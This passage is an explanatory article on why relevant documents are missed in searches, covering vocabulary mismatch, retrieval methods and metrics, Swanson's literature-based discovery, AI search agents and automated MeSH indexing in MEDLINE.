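# Finding Relevant Evidence Filed Under Unexpected Terms in AI-Assisted Research

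## Why relevant documents sit under other words and labels

Document retrieval means finding the documents in a collection that help answer a question. Lawyers, doctors, patent examiners and scientists depend on it, and they now leave more and more of the searching to AI systems. A search can fail by returning useless documents, which the searcher notices on reading them, or by missing useful ones, which the searcher may never notice. Often the missing document is filed under a word or subject heading that nobody thought to try.

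Suppose an engineer wants to know why small drones lose lift in freezing fog. She searches a technical library for "drone propeller icing" and gets forty results, nearly all about drones. The library's best measurements are in a report on "rime accretion on turbine blades". Rime is the ice that forms when fog droplets freeze on contact, so the report deals with her problem, but it contains none of her three search words. The search misses it, and she can't tell that from the results page.

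Four causes can hide a relevant document. The simplest is vocabulary mismatch, where the author used other words for the same thing. Second, the document may sit in another class. Many collections use classification codes to place documents in a hierarchy of subjects, and a librarian could correctly put the turbine report under wind power while the engineer looks only under aeronautics. Third, a label may be wrong or missing. Indexers describe documents with terms from a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of subject terms, and an indexer may have chosen "corrosion" for the report or forgotten "icing". Software that assigns medical subject headings makes such errors too. Fourth, a document's relevance may appear only after an inference. A mathematician might have proved how fast ice can build up on any rotating surface in a cloud of droplets. The proof never mentions aircraft, and its class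 and labels are correct, yet it answers the engineer's question as a special case. Someone has to work out that a propeller meets the conditions of the theorem before the paper looks relevant.

These causes need different remedies. A longer list of synonyms would lead the engineer to the turbine report but would not help anyone find the theorem. Learning how the library classifies wind power would help her find a correctly classified report, but not one with the wrong code. The causes also overlap, since fields with separate classes tend to have separate vocabularies.

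### How often two people choose the same word

In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) at Bell Laboratories studied the words that people spontaneously chose for things in five domains. In every domain, the probability that two people favoured the same term for the same thing was below 0.20.

The researchers collected people's word choices without using a search system. They had 48 secretarial and high-school students write instructions for correcting a marked-up text, and kept the main verb of each instruction. Another 337 university students described 50 common objects so that someone else could guess them. Thirty homemakers named the category of items from a swap-and-sale list, and 24 cooks, from novices to teachers of cookery, wrote index words for 188 recipes. For each thing, the researchers estimated the chance that two people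 chosen at random had used the same word, which is the sum of the squared shares of all the words. For example, if 50 percent of people say "remove", 30 percent say "delete" and 20 percent say "omit", the chance is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. In the study, the averages ranged from 0.07 for the editing verbs to 0.18 for the recipes.

The cookery teachers agreed with one another no more than the novices did, and if anything less. Even the same typist, meeting the same type of correction twice, used the same verb only 34 percent of the time.

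A system that accepts only one word for each thing, chosen by its designer, will often fail on 80 to 90 percent of attempts. Choosing a better word helps only partly. The most popular name for each thing would have matched between 15 and 36 percent of attempts, depending on the domain and the method of estimate, and the three most popular names together would have matched between 37 and 67 percent. Furnas and colleagues therefore proposed "unlimited aliasing", in which the system stores every word that people use for a thing.

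Collecting all those words by hand is laborious, but language models can now propose them. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) describes a system that adds terms to both documents and queries. Before any search, a model adds to each document terms that a user might type but the text lacks, such as synonyms and abbreviations. When a query arrives, the model adds terms that a relevant document would probably contain. A filter then discards terms that do not occur in the collection or are too common to narrow the search. The prompt has to specify that the terms must be new, because models tend to reuse existing ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *tRAG* that when GPT-3, now an old model, wrote artificial queries for a document, 80 to 90 percent of the query terms were already in that document. In a widely used set of retrieval tests, by contrast, about 60 percent of the terms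 in real queries were absent from the relevant document.

### How each kind of search selects documents

A Boolean query combines words with AND, OR and NOT. The system keeps an index that lists the documents containing each word. For AND it keeps the documents on both lists, for OR it merges the lists, and for NOT it removes the documents on the second list. A document that fails one required condition is excluded, even if it meets all the others. The engineer could have found the turbine report with "(propeller OR blades) AND (icing OR rime)", but only if she already knew the word "rime". A Boolean query can also test for subject terms and classification codes, which helps when the words of a document are hard to guess, provided that the indexer chose the term the searcher expects.

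Lexical retrieval also works from shared words, but it ranks the documents instead of accepting or rejecting them. The usual formula, BM25, adds up a score over the words of the query:

score = sum over query words of IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / Lₐᵥ))

In the formula, f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length, and Lₐᵥ is the average length in the collection. IDF is a weight that is high for words few documents contain. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score, and b controls how strongly the formula penalises long documents; common values are 1.2 and 0.75. With these values, in a document of average length, a word that occurs once contributes 1.0 times its IDF, a word that occurs ten times contributes 1.96 times, and the contribution never exceeds 2.2 times. A word that does not occur contributes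 nothing, so the turbine report scores zero for "drone propeller icing", however good its measurements are.

Sotic and Kamps, in *Hedge Removal, Query Drift, and the Simulation Gap in Tip-of-the-Tongue Retrieval*, show how often a search misses the right document when people describe something whose name they have forgotten, such as a film "with the blue alien". They ran BM25 over 6.5 million documents, and the right document was among the first hundred results for only 32 percent of the official test queries. The share was 66 percent on a practice set that they believed consisted mainly of queries written by a language model, so tests with artificial queries can make vocabulary mismatch look milder than it is.

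Dense retrieval matches documents to a query by comparing vectors instead of words. A neural network called the encoder turns the query and each document into vectors of the same length, each a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The system returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Developers train the encoder on pairs of queries and relevant documents, adjusting it until the vectors in each pair are close together. If the encoder has learned from these pairs that "icing" and "rime accretion" occur in similar contexts, the engineer finds her report without knowing its vocabulary.

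Dense retrieval can still miss relevant documents that use different words from the query. It compresses a whole text into a single vector, which, according to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), blurs rare names, serial numbers and other exact terms that lexical retrieval catches easily. It can also fail on everyday language. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) tested it on agricultural advice, where farmers' questions describe "leaves turning yellow" and the documents refer to the Tungro virus. The first ten results contained 9.3 percent of the relevant documents for the farmers' questions, compared with 97.0 percent for safety questions that used the documents' chemical codes and variety names.

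A larger encoder does not necessarily find more of the documents that are worded differently from the question. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) tested questions about software vulnerabilities whose authoritative answer is in the vendor's release note. A small encoder succeeded on 13 percent of the questions and a stronger one on 7 percent. The stronger encoder was better at matching the questions with vulnerability announcements, which crowded out the release notes.

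Methods that measure similarity have even more trouble when a paper's relevance has to be inferred. In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 computer scientists which earlier papers had advanced, or could have advanced, 207 of their recent projects. The papers they named were no more similar to the original research question than related papers they had looked at and rejected. The best dense retriever, searching a collection of 191,000 papers, placed 48 percent of the named papers in its first twenty results. The study is the clearest available evidence that a paper's topical similarity to a question can be a poor guide to its usefulness, but it covers only one discipline and relies on researchers reconstructing their own thinking afterwards.

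Citation searching finds documents by following citations instead of matching words. The searcher starts with a document she knows is relevant, checks its reference list for earlier documents, looks for later documents that cite it, and repeats both steps with each new find. A program can do the same on a citation graph, a network of papers linked by citations. *Structurally-bounded Agentic Graph Exploration for Evidence-Grounded Scholarly DeepSearch* (2026) ranks papers by a random walk over such a graph. The program moves from paper to paper along the citations, taking account of how recent the papers are, and ranks those it reaches most often highest. On two sets of test questions, it did as well as other methods or better, at a much lower cost than general research agents. Citation searching requires a starting document, and it can't lead from one group of researchers' papers to another's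 if the two groups never cite each other.

The table sets the four kinds of search against the four causes.

| | Other words | Another class | Wrong or missing label | Relevance by inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | Misses the document unless the query lists its words | Misses it if the query is limited to one class | Misses it if the query relies on the label | Misses it |
| Lexical (BM25) | Misses it or ranks it low | No direct effect, but words often differ between classes | No effect if the index covers the full text | Misses it |
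| Dense | Often finds it; weak on rare names and on everyday wording | No direct effect | No effect if the encoder reads the text itself | Usually ranks it no higher than merely related work |
| Citation | No effect | Finds it if a citation crosses between the classes | No effect | Finds it only if an author has already seen the connection and cited it |

### Recall, precision and nDCG

Suppose the library holds ten documents relevant to the engineer's question, and a search returns five, four of which are relevant. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, here 4/5 or 0.8. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the search returns, here 4/10 or 0.4. For ranked results, people usually fix a cut-off, so recall@20 is the recall of the first twenty results.

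A search can have respectable recall and still miss every relevant document outside the question's field. If a question in aeronautics has ten relevant documents, six in aeronautics and four in wind power, a search that finds only the six has a recall of 0.6. Its cross-domain recall, which counts only relevant documents outside the question's field or class, is zero.

Unlike those two measures, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top within the cut-off. In its simplest form, each relevant document scores 1/log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 at the first rank, 0.63 at the second, 0.5 at the third and 0.39 at the fifth. nDCG is the sum of these scores divided by the largest possible sum. If two relevant documents exist and a system puts them at ranks 2 and 5, the sum is 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02. The ideal order, ranks 1 and 2, would give 1.63, so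 nDCG is 0.62. Recall@5 is 1.0 for both orders.

Precision is easy to measure because the searcher can read the results and count the relevant ones. Recall is harder to measure because its denominator includes relevant documents that nobody has found. If thirty more relevant reports turned up in the library's basement, the engineer's recall would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, even though her search results had not changed.

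Test builders get around this with relevance labels, which record that a given document is relevant to a given query. Some ask people to judge documents. Others infer relevance from citations, which takes less work but misses some relevant documents. In the study by Kim and colleagues, researchers also judged papers that their own publications had not cited. For questions asked from the perspective of a particular subfield, these uncited papers made up 43.6 percent of the papers the researchers called useful. A test built only from the reference lists would have counted all of them as irrelevant. Without labels, searchers can only estimate how many relevant documents they haven't seen.

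### Blair and Maron's test of STAIRS

The best-known estimate of that kind comes from Blair and Maron (1985). In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, they tested STAIRS, an IBM system for Boolean full-text searching, on the papers of a large corporate lawsuit. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or roughly 350,000 pages. In *STAIRS Redux*, Blair (1996) identified the case as a $237 million suit over the construction of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid-transit system. He also recalled IBM's claim, based on its internal studies, that STAIRS retrieved 80 to 90 percent of relevant documents.

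The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case and the system turned them into queries. The lawyers graded the retrieved documents as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. They sent the paralegals back for more until they could state in writing that they had over 75 percent of the relevant documents, the share they regarded as essential to the defence. The researchers then measured recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their sampling.

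For most requests, fewer than 2 percent of the documents in the collection were relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have contained almost none. Blair and Maron instead drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing that their own searches had not retrieved them. The researchers used the share of relevant documents in each sample to estimate how many the searches had missed. This estimate left out relevant documents outside the sampled parts, so the resulting recall figure is an upper limit.

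Average precision was 79.0 percent and average recall was 20.0 percent. Recall for individual requests ranged from 2.8 to 78.7 percent. The lawyers thought they had found three quarters of the relevant documents, but they had found a fifth at most. Blair and Maron had a lawyer search in place of the paralegal on five requests, and it made no statistically significant difference.

The missed documents show vocabulary mismatch within a single company's files. The lawyers searched for an "accident", but people it might have embarrassed had called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with the remark that everybody knew why they were there. A query for "steel quantity" missed documents that only counted girders, beams and frames, a connection that depends more on inference than on synonyms. The device targeted by a search for "trap correction" was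 also called "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" and "air truck". The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing such names and stopped because they ran out of time.

Single words often retrieved thousands of documents, so the paralegals added more words with AND to get a readable number. Blair and Maron calculated how this lowers the chance of finding a relevant document. Suppose the searcher thinks of one word with probability 0.6 and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7, while for a second word the figures are 0.5 and 0.6. A query joining both words then finds the document with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.13. With five words and every probability at 0.7, the chance is below 0.03. The calculation treats the words as independent. Related words tend to occur together, so the real loss is probably smaller, but each added AND can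 only remove documents from the results.

Salton (1986), a pioneer of automatic text retrieval, objected that such performance was typical of operational systems, and even good by their standards. This defends STAIRS against the charge of being unusually bad, but it doesn't challenge the measurement. Earlier tests with better results had used collections of fewer than 760 documents, where a searcher can read everything a broad query returns. The 20 percent figure comes from one collection, two lawyers and the technology of the time, so it shouldn't be taken as the recall of a modern system. The searchers' overestimate of their own recall is less specific to that period, because searchers today still see only the documents that a query returns.

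### Where a search agent can lose a document

The paralegals worked in rounds of searching, reading and searching again. A search agent, a language model that issues searches, reads the results and decides what to search next, works in much the same way. *OpenResearcher* (2026) divides this work into searching the collection, opening a promising document, and finding a passage within it. A relevant document can therefore be left out because no search returned it, the agent saw it in a list but did not open it, or the agent opened it but did not use it.

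*Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures recall separately at each of these stages. The researchers have agents search for prior art, the earlier public disclosures against which a patent office judges an application, and compare the results with the documents the human examiner cited. Suppose the examiner cited four documents. If the agent's searches return three of them, the agent opens two and its final report relies on one, then searched recall is 0.75, visited recall is 0.5 and selected recall is 0.25. From the 0.25 alone, researchers could not tell whether to improve the searching or the reading.

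Exposure, meaning that a relevant document appears at least once among the results an agent sees, limits everything that follows, because later steps cannot recover a document that no search returned. Sotic and Kamps had a dense model reorder the first hundred BM25 results, which raised the share of queries with the right document in the top ten from 18 to 20 percent. Reordering could not help the two thirds of queries whose target was not among those hundred.

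Searching repeatedly does not necessarily raise that ceiling. In tests by Kim and colleagues, agents that could call the best dense retriever without limit reached a recall@20 of 0.42, compared with 0.48 for the retriever alone. These agents ran on models whose training data ended in June 2024, before any of the finished papers appeared. An agent built on the much newer Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data may well have included those papers, reached 0.51. Each new query still went through a retriever that ranks by similarity, and similarity poorly predicted what the scientists had found useful.

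An agent has to decide whether to open a document from the little it can see beforehand. In the patent environment of Wang and colleagues, the search tools return only titles, abstracts and bibliographic details, and the agent must open a patent to read its claims. A patent in unfamiliar vocabulary is therefore less likely to rank high in the search results, and less likely to be opened when it does appear. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that what an agent has already found also shapes what it opens next, so the opened documents are not a representative sample of those it could have opened. For example, an agent that starts with papers on drones will tend to keep opening papers on drones.

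Documents that an agent opens but does not select are the hardest to interpret. The agent may have missed a document's relevance, for example by failing to infer that a general theorem applies to a propeller. Or it may have chosen an equally good document that the examiner never cited, which selected recall does not count.

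## Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome: two medical literatures that did not cite each other

In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small arteries in the fingers close, and the fingers turn white and numb. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that dietary fish oil might help. He worked entirely from published papers, some describing what fish oil does to the blood and others describing what is wrong with the blood of Raynaud's patients. Nobody had published the connection between them.

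According to *EpiphaNet*, an article on a later discovery tool, Swanson began by searching for Raynaud's and found a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. He then looked for papers on these blood properties whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Fish oil also makes platelets less likely to clump together, which they do too readily in Raynaud's patients. Vascular reactivity, or how readily blood vessels narrow and widen, was another link. Garfield (1994), in *Linking Literatures*, writes that Swanson then used a citation index to confirm that the two groups of papers were isolated from each other, before he worked through the medical argument.

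In *Two Medical Literatures That Are Logically but Not Bibliographically Connected*, Swanson (1987) compared 25 articles on fish oil's effects on blood with 34 articles on how similar blood changes might ease Raynaud's. He found virtually no references from either group to the other. He also looked for later papers that cited both groups, earlier papers that both groups cited, and subject headings that tended to occur in both, but none of these suggested a connection. A citation search starting from any of the 59 articles would probably not have reached the other group, and a Boolean query for "Raynaud AND fish oil" would have found no paper making the connection. Swanson called such cases "undiscovered public knowledge".

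### What the clinical trial found

Doctors at Albany Medical College soon tested fish oil on patients in a double-blind trial. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, 1989) reports that they randomly assigned 32 people to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. They exposed the patients to cold and timed how long blood flow in a finger took to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes at the start to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

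Fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, but not those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease such as scleroderma. Of the 11 patients with primary Raynaud's on fish oil who had an attack in the first test, five could not be made to have one at the six-week or twelve-week visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

In a letter to the journal that published his 1987 article, Swanson (1989) presented the trial as support for his general claim that unconnected literatures can be a source of new knowledge. The trial does support the fish-oil hypothesis, but the comparison among patients with primary Raynaud's included 20 people and was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). The trial measured blood pressure, blood flow and the onset of attacks, so it tested whether fish oil helps but not whether thinner blood is the reason.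 One success also cannot show how often this way of searching produces a good hypothesis.

### The A-B-C procedure

Swanson's work started a field called literature-based discovery. In his notation, C is the problem, such as a disease, A is a possible remedy or cause, and B is something that papers have linked to each of them separately. The search runs as follows:

1. Retrieve the papers on C.
2. Collect the terms that these papers link to C. These are the B terms.
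3. For each B term, find the other things that papers link to it. These are the candidates for A.
4. Remove every candidate that some paper already links directly to C.
5. Discard B terms that are too general to be informative, rank the remaining candidates, for example by how many B terms they share with C, and have an expert read the papers behind the best ones.

In a hypothetical library of eight papers, each paper links two terms. Three link Raynaud's to blood viscosity, platelet aggregation and volunteers. Two link fish oil to blood viscosity and platelet aggregation. One links the drug nifedipine to platelet aggregation, another links nifedipine to Raynaud's, and the last links sunscreen to volunteers. A searcher starting from Raynaud's reaches fish oil by two routes, and nifedipine and sunscreen by one each. She removes nifedipine because a paper already connects it with Raynaud's.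 She also removes "volunteers" because the term is too general, which eliminates the only route to sunscreen and leaves fish oil as the one remaining candidate.

A program can do this for every pair of terms at once. Preiss and Stevenson (2017), in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, store the links in a matrix M, with a row and a column for each term and a positive number wherever papers link two terms. Multiplying M by itself counts the routes through one intermediate term. If every link counts as 1, the entry for Raynaud's and fish oil in the toy library is 1 × 1 for viscosity, plus 1 × 1 for platelets, plus 1 × 0 for volunteers, which makes 2. The new candidates are the non-zero entries of

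norm(M²) − norm(M)

where norm turns every positive entry into 1, so that the subtraction removes the pairs that papers already link.

The number of candidates grows very quickly. If each term is linked to 100 others, a search from one disease passes through 100 intermediate (B) terms to as many as 10,000 candidates, and allowing two intermediate terms in a row raises the maximum to a million. Preiss, Stevenson and Gaizauskas (2015), in *Exploring relation types for literature-based discovery*, counted the candidates in medical abstracts from 2000 to 2005. When they treated any two terms in the same abstract as linked and applied no further filters for synonyms or type of term, they got 87 billion pairs, or about 179,000 for the average term.

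Many of the routes between the two literatures are worthless. In one test on papers from 1960 to 1985, Preiss and colleagues used software that extracts statements such as "X treats Y" from sentences, a stricter method than counting shared abstracts. The program still connected Raynaud's with fish oil only through "patient" and "volunteer helper". It missed blood viscosity because the medical thesaurus had separate entries for "Raynaud disease" and "Raynaud phenomenon", which the program treated as different conditions. Merging synonyms restored the link. Mismatched terms can therefore disrupt a chain of inference as well as a simple search.

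### Migraine and magnesium

In open discovery, a researcher starts from C alone and looks for an unknown A to generate hypotheses. In closed discovery, the researcher names both A and C and looks only for the B terms that might connect them. This suits someone who already has a hunch and leaves far fewer possible connections to examine.

Swanson's second well-known case, from 1988, connected migraine with magnesium deficiency. He analysed 65 articles on migraine and 63 on magnesium, and found eleven indirect connections. For example, magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that moves across the brain's cortex, and other papers suggested that spreading depression plays a part in migraine. None of the migraine articles cited any of the magnesium articles, or vice versa. A few earlier papers had linked magnesium and migraine directly, but the idea had been neglected.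 Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) reported in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that more than 12 research groups had since found magnesium deficiency in migraine or a favourable response to supplements.

Swanson and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser also wrote Arrowsmith, a program for closed discovery that lists the words and phrases common to the titles of two sets of papers. In *Ranking Indirect Connections in Literature-Based Discovery*, Swanson, Smalheiser and Torvik (2006) used it to repeat the magnesium search on papers from before 1988. The list had 1,410 terms, and only 43 of them pointed to any of the eleven connections.

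To bring useful terms nearer the top, they gave each term a weight based on the subject headings of the papers in which it appeared:

weight = 100 × shared headings / (papers on the A side × papers on the C side)

Suppose "ischemia" appears in the titles of two magnesium papers and three migraine papers, and the two sets share three subject headings. The weight of "ischemia" is then 100 × 3 / (2 × 3), or 50. If the magnesium papers were about the heart and the migraine papers about the brain, they would probably share fewer headings and the weight would be lower. Dropping terms with a weight below 1 shortened the list to 466 terms, and recall still averaged 88 percent across the eleven connections. Swanson and colleagues called the result suggestive because they had tested the method only on this one case, whose answers they knew.

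### Two objections

Much of the field tested its systems by checking whether they could rediscover Swanson's own examples. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt (2008), in *Evaluation of Literature-Based Discovery Systems*, objected that a system might return thousands of candidates and pass because one of them was magnesium, however poor the rest were. Researchers who know the answer can also adjust a system until it produces that answer. Moreau, Hardiman and colleagues (2024), in *Mining impactful discoveries from the biomedical literature*, found that most evaluation still relied on this small set of cases. With so few, adding or removing one can change which system looks better.

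The other objection is that the inference itself can be wrong, because two things can share a term without either affecting the other. The survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that most paths through a large network of concepts are scientifically meaningless, and that a path has value only if evidence supports each link and the links together form a coherent mechanism or prediction.

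Even well-supported links can imply opposite effects. Clinical evidence suggested that the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but Swanson and Smalheiser found an intermediate link implying that it could worsen patients' cognitive problems. A program that ranks candidates by counting shared terms would rank the drug higher for both links. Swanson and Smalheiser meant A-B-C chains to draw attention to associations that might be worth investigating, not to prove them, and they thought that recognising a meaningful association required expert knowledge.

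### Tests that hide later papers

A time-sliced test replaces the handful of famous cases with many later ones. Researchers choose a cut-off date, run the system only on papers published before it, and check which predicted links appear in later papers. They can then calculate recall and precision for links instead of documents. Researchers can also score search agents by hiding later papers from them.

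Preiss and Stevenson ran such a test on the medical literature up to the end of 2005. In abstracts published from 2006 to 2015, their software found 1,193,495 pairs of terms whose relation no earlier abstract had stated.

| Method | Predicted pairs | Pairs that appeared later | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One intermediate term, synonyms merged | 1,049 million | 526,363 | 0.05% | 44.1% |
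| Also removing 70 unhelpful types of term | 387 million | 268,327 | 0.07% | 22.5% |
| Also removing links between very highly connected terms | 131 million | 213,193 | 0.16% | 17.9% |
| One or two intermediate terms, synonyms merged | 3,733 million | 534,301 | 0.01% | 44.8% |

The simplest method predicted almost half of the new links, but only one prediction in 2,000 came true. The strictest filter improved that to about one in 600 but cut recall by more than half. Allowing a second intermediate term added 2.7 billion predictions, of which fewer than 8,000 came true. Filtering also removed the link between fish oil and Raynaud's. With synonyms merged, the only single terms connecting the two in this system were "operating theatre" and "set of teeth", which the filters rightly discarded.

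The precision figures are lower bounds, because some predictions may come true after the test period and others may be too obvious for anyone to publish. However, Moreau and colleagues point out that most of the links that do appear are not discoveries. Two terms can appear in the same paper by chance, or because one is a kind of the other, as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis is a kind of neurodegenerative disease. A test that counts every new co-occurrence as a success therefore measures how well a system predicts co-occurrence.

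One remedy is to count only explicit statements of a relation, as Preiss and colleagues did in a test with papers from 2006 to 2010. About one in 160 predictions came true when they also built the predictions from extracted statements, compared with one in 19,000 when they built them from words that appeared in the same abstract. The comparison somewhat favours extracted statements, because the same extraction software helped to produce the list of correct answers. Moreau and colleagues propose counting only links whose mentions surge after they first appear, as would be expected after an important discovery. They acknowledge that this could leave out discoveries in small research communities, where people may be most likely to overlook a connection.

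Time-sliced tests therefore address the objection about hand-picked examples much better than the objection about causes. When two terms appear together in the literature for the first time, this shows only that somebody wrote about both subjects. Finding out whether one affects the other still takes an experiment such as the Albany trial.

### Language models and the cut-off date

Language models can read the papers behind a candidate link, a task earlier programs left to the expert. *SKiM-GPT*, for example, combines an A-B-C search with a language model that evaluates the resulting hypotheses. But using a language model also makes a time-sliced test harder to trust, because hiding papers from the search does not remove them from the model's training data. A model trained on text about fish oil and Raynaud's can repeat the known connection instead of inferring it.

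*BioDisco* (2025) describes cooperating agents that propose biomedical hypotheses. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4.1, which has a knowledge cut-off of 1 June 2024. The researchers gave the system only data and literature from before a given date and checked whether it could predict later discoveries. They also had nine researchers in cardiovascular disease and immunology judge its hypotheses, since a hypothesis can be sensible even if nobody has tested it yet.

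ForeSCITE, the system in *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries* (2026), generates hypotheses by extrapolating how the conclusions of biomedical papers have shifted over time. Its hypotheses covered more of the range of later conclusions than those of systems that relied on prompting or on retrieved papers. The study also found that new pairs of biomedical entities are common in ordinary research. Of 628,434 pairs in conclusions written by people, 161,625 (about 26 percent) were absent from the earlier papers used for training. Producing an unseen pair is therefore not unusual, and the researchers compared ForeSCITE's success rate with that of pairs drawn at random.

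Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, tested for prior knowledge directly. They dated each link between a disease and a drug target, usually a protein that a drug acts on, by its first clinical trial. They rebuilt a network of biomedical facts as it stood at the end of each year from 2020, and asked six open models which targets would enter a first trial for a disease in the following year. This let them compare links dated before and after each model's training cut-off.

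Without access to the network, the models ranked targets about as well as a simple count of each target's past trials in the same area of medicine. This was also true for predictions about trials after the models' training cut-offs, which memory of the trials themselves cannot explain. But a count of past trials favours targets that researchers are already pursuing, so matching it is little evidence that a model can find a neglected connection like Swanson's.

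## MEDLINE: subject headings assigned by software

Swanson and colleagues ranked the links between migraine and magnesium using subject headings that people had chosen for each article. Software now chooses most of the headings in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical articles. The headings come from a controlled vocabulary called Medical Subject Headings, or MeSH. Many people search MEDLINE through PubMed, a free website that also holds records without headings, such as preprints.

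MeSH gives searchers a single term for a concept that authors describe in different words. Wilson, in *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, gives the example of an article that mentions only "heart attacks". If its record has the heading Myocardial Infarction, a search for that heading finds it. Searching by heading can also exclude articles that merely mention a subject. Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, point out that a word search for "diabetes" retrieves a study whose abstract says it excluded patients with diabetes, while a search by heading should not.

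### From human indexers to MTIX

Human indexers worked from the full article and gave it roughly 10 to 15 headings, but they could not keep up with the literature. The National Library of Medicine's *NLM Office Hours* (2022) puts the backlog at about 600,000 articles in early 2021, with more than a million new ones arriving each year.

The National Library of Medicine automated the work of assigning headings gradually. Its *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (2021) recounts that a program called the Medical Text Indexer had suggested headings to indexers since 2002. Starting in 2011, the program drafted the headings for some journals, and indexers corrected the drafts. By April 2022, a version called MTIA was choosing the headings for all MEDLINE journals, and people reviewed only some of the results. A neural system called MTIX replaced it in April 2024.

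MTIA worked mainly by matching words. It searched the title and abstract for headings, synonyms and trigger phrases listed in a dictionary, and it also collected headings from similar records already in MEDLINE. It ranked these candidates, partly by how often and where the matching words occurred, and then applied hundreds of rules that people had written over the years. One rule added the heading Humans when the word "patients" appeared, except in veterinary journals.

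MTIX learned from millions of records published between 2007 and 2022, whose headings human indexers had chosen. It uses a new article's title, abstract, journal name and year to estimate how likely each heading is to fit. The National Library of Medicine's *Supplemental Q&A from NLM Office Hours* (2024) describes three models whose predictions the system averages. One is a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short stretches of text. The other two are versions of BiomedBERT, a language model trained on biomedical writing, which take the names of candidate headings as input along with the article's details. The library refers readers to *A Neural Text Ranking Approach for Automatic MeSH Indexing* (Rae, Mork and Demner-Fushman) for the method. MTIX can recognise the concept Hip Fractures in "complex fractures and dislocations of the hip", even though the heading's two words are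 far apart and in reverse order.

Neither system uses the full text, because the library's licences with publishers do not allow it. The library also tested authors' keywords and found that only a minority were useful. The age and sex of the people in a study often appear only in the body of the article, sometimes in a table. MTIX can predict some of these details because it learned from headings that indexers had based on the full text. But it can only predict the headings that usually accompany a given kind of abstract. If an article reports an unexpected side effect only in the body, MTIX will probably not assign a heading for that side effect.

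New headings are harder for MTIX than for MTIA. The library could add a new term to MTIA's dictionary, but MTIX needs many examples of articles with and without the term, and people no longer index large numbers of articles by hand. When MTIX launched, the library planned to use word matching for new headings. In January 2026, the National Library of Medicine's *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026) warned that MTIX would keep assigning some 2025 headings for two to three months while the library retrained it.

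### Missing headings and false headings

MTIA made two kinds of error in indexing an article about a video that teaches families about chronic urticaria, a persistent itchy rash. It assigned the heading Copper, probably because the authors had shortened "chronic urticaria" to "CU", the chemical symbol for copper. It also assigned no heading related to education, although Patient Education as Topic was available.

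The false heading lowers precision because a search for Copper returns an article on a rash, and the missing heading lowers recall because a search for Patient Education as Topic misses the article.

A single misreading can cause both errors. Wilson found an editorial called "Tackling Metastasis" under Football and Athletic Performance, with no heading for cancer.

Amar-Zifkin and colleagues tried to measure how often MTIA left out something important. They drew 998 records at random from 20 days in February and March 2023, none of which had been reviewed by a human. They excluded 287 that had too little information or were outside clinical health, which left 711. Two librarians listed the main concepts in each record's title and abstract without seeing its headings, then checked whether the headings covered those concepts.

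The headings were adequate for 377 records (53 percent) and deficient for 334 (47 percent). In 307 records (43.2 percent of those assessed), a significant concept was missing. A total of 68 records had a heading that was too general, such as Oxygen for an article on oxygen therapy, and 17 had a qualifier attached to the wrong heading. Some records had more than one problem.

The librarians did not count false headings systematically, but they traced several to the way MTIA worked. It assigned the heading "Infant, Newborn" to a study of undernutrition in older Ethiopians, probably because most similar records concerned infants. It also assigned the heading for cancer to a study of older patients "without cancer".

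The study had no comparison group of human-indexed records, so it cannot show how much better people would have done. Indexers often disagree about which secondary topics should get a heading. The librarians were not trained indexers, and they did not check beforehand that they agreed on each article's main concepts. Their findings are still worrying for anyone who searches by headings alone, because the concepts they found missing were ones they would have searched for.

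Human indexers would probably have caught some of these errors by reading past the abstract. But the librarians judged the headings from the same title and abstract that MTIA used, so much of what they found missing was in the text the software used.

### Human trials removed as animal studies

Systematic reviewers, who try to find every study on a question, often use a standard filter to remove animal research. The filter removes any record that has the heading Animals, or a narrower animal heading, unless the record also has the heading Humans. A human study that lacks the heading Humans therefore stays in the results unless it has an animal heading. An unnecessary animal heading can lower recall because the searcher is using headings to exclude records.

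In *Filtering failure*, Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2025) examined the records that the filter removed from a search for randomised trials published in 2021 and 2022. Two reviewers screened each record to see whether it described a human study, counting laboratory work on human cells.

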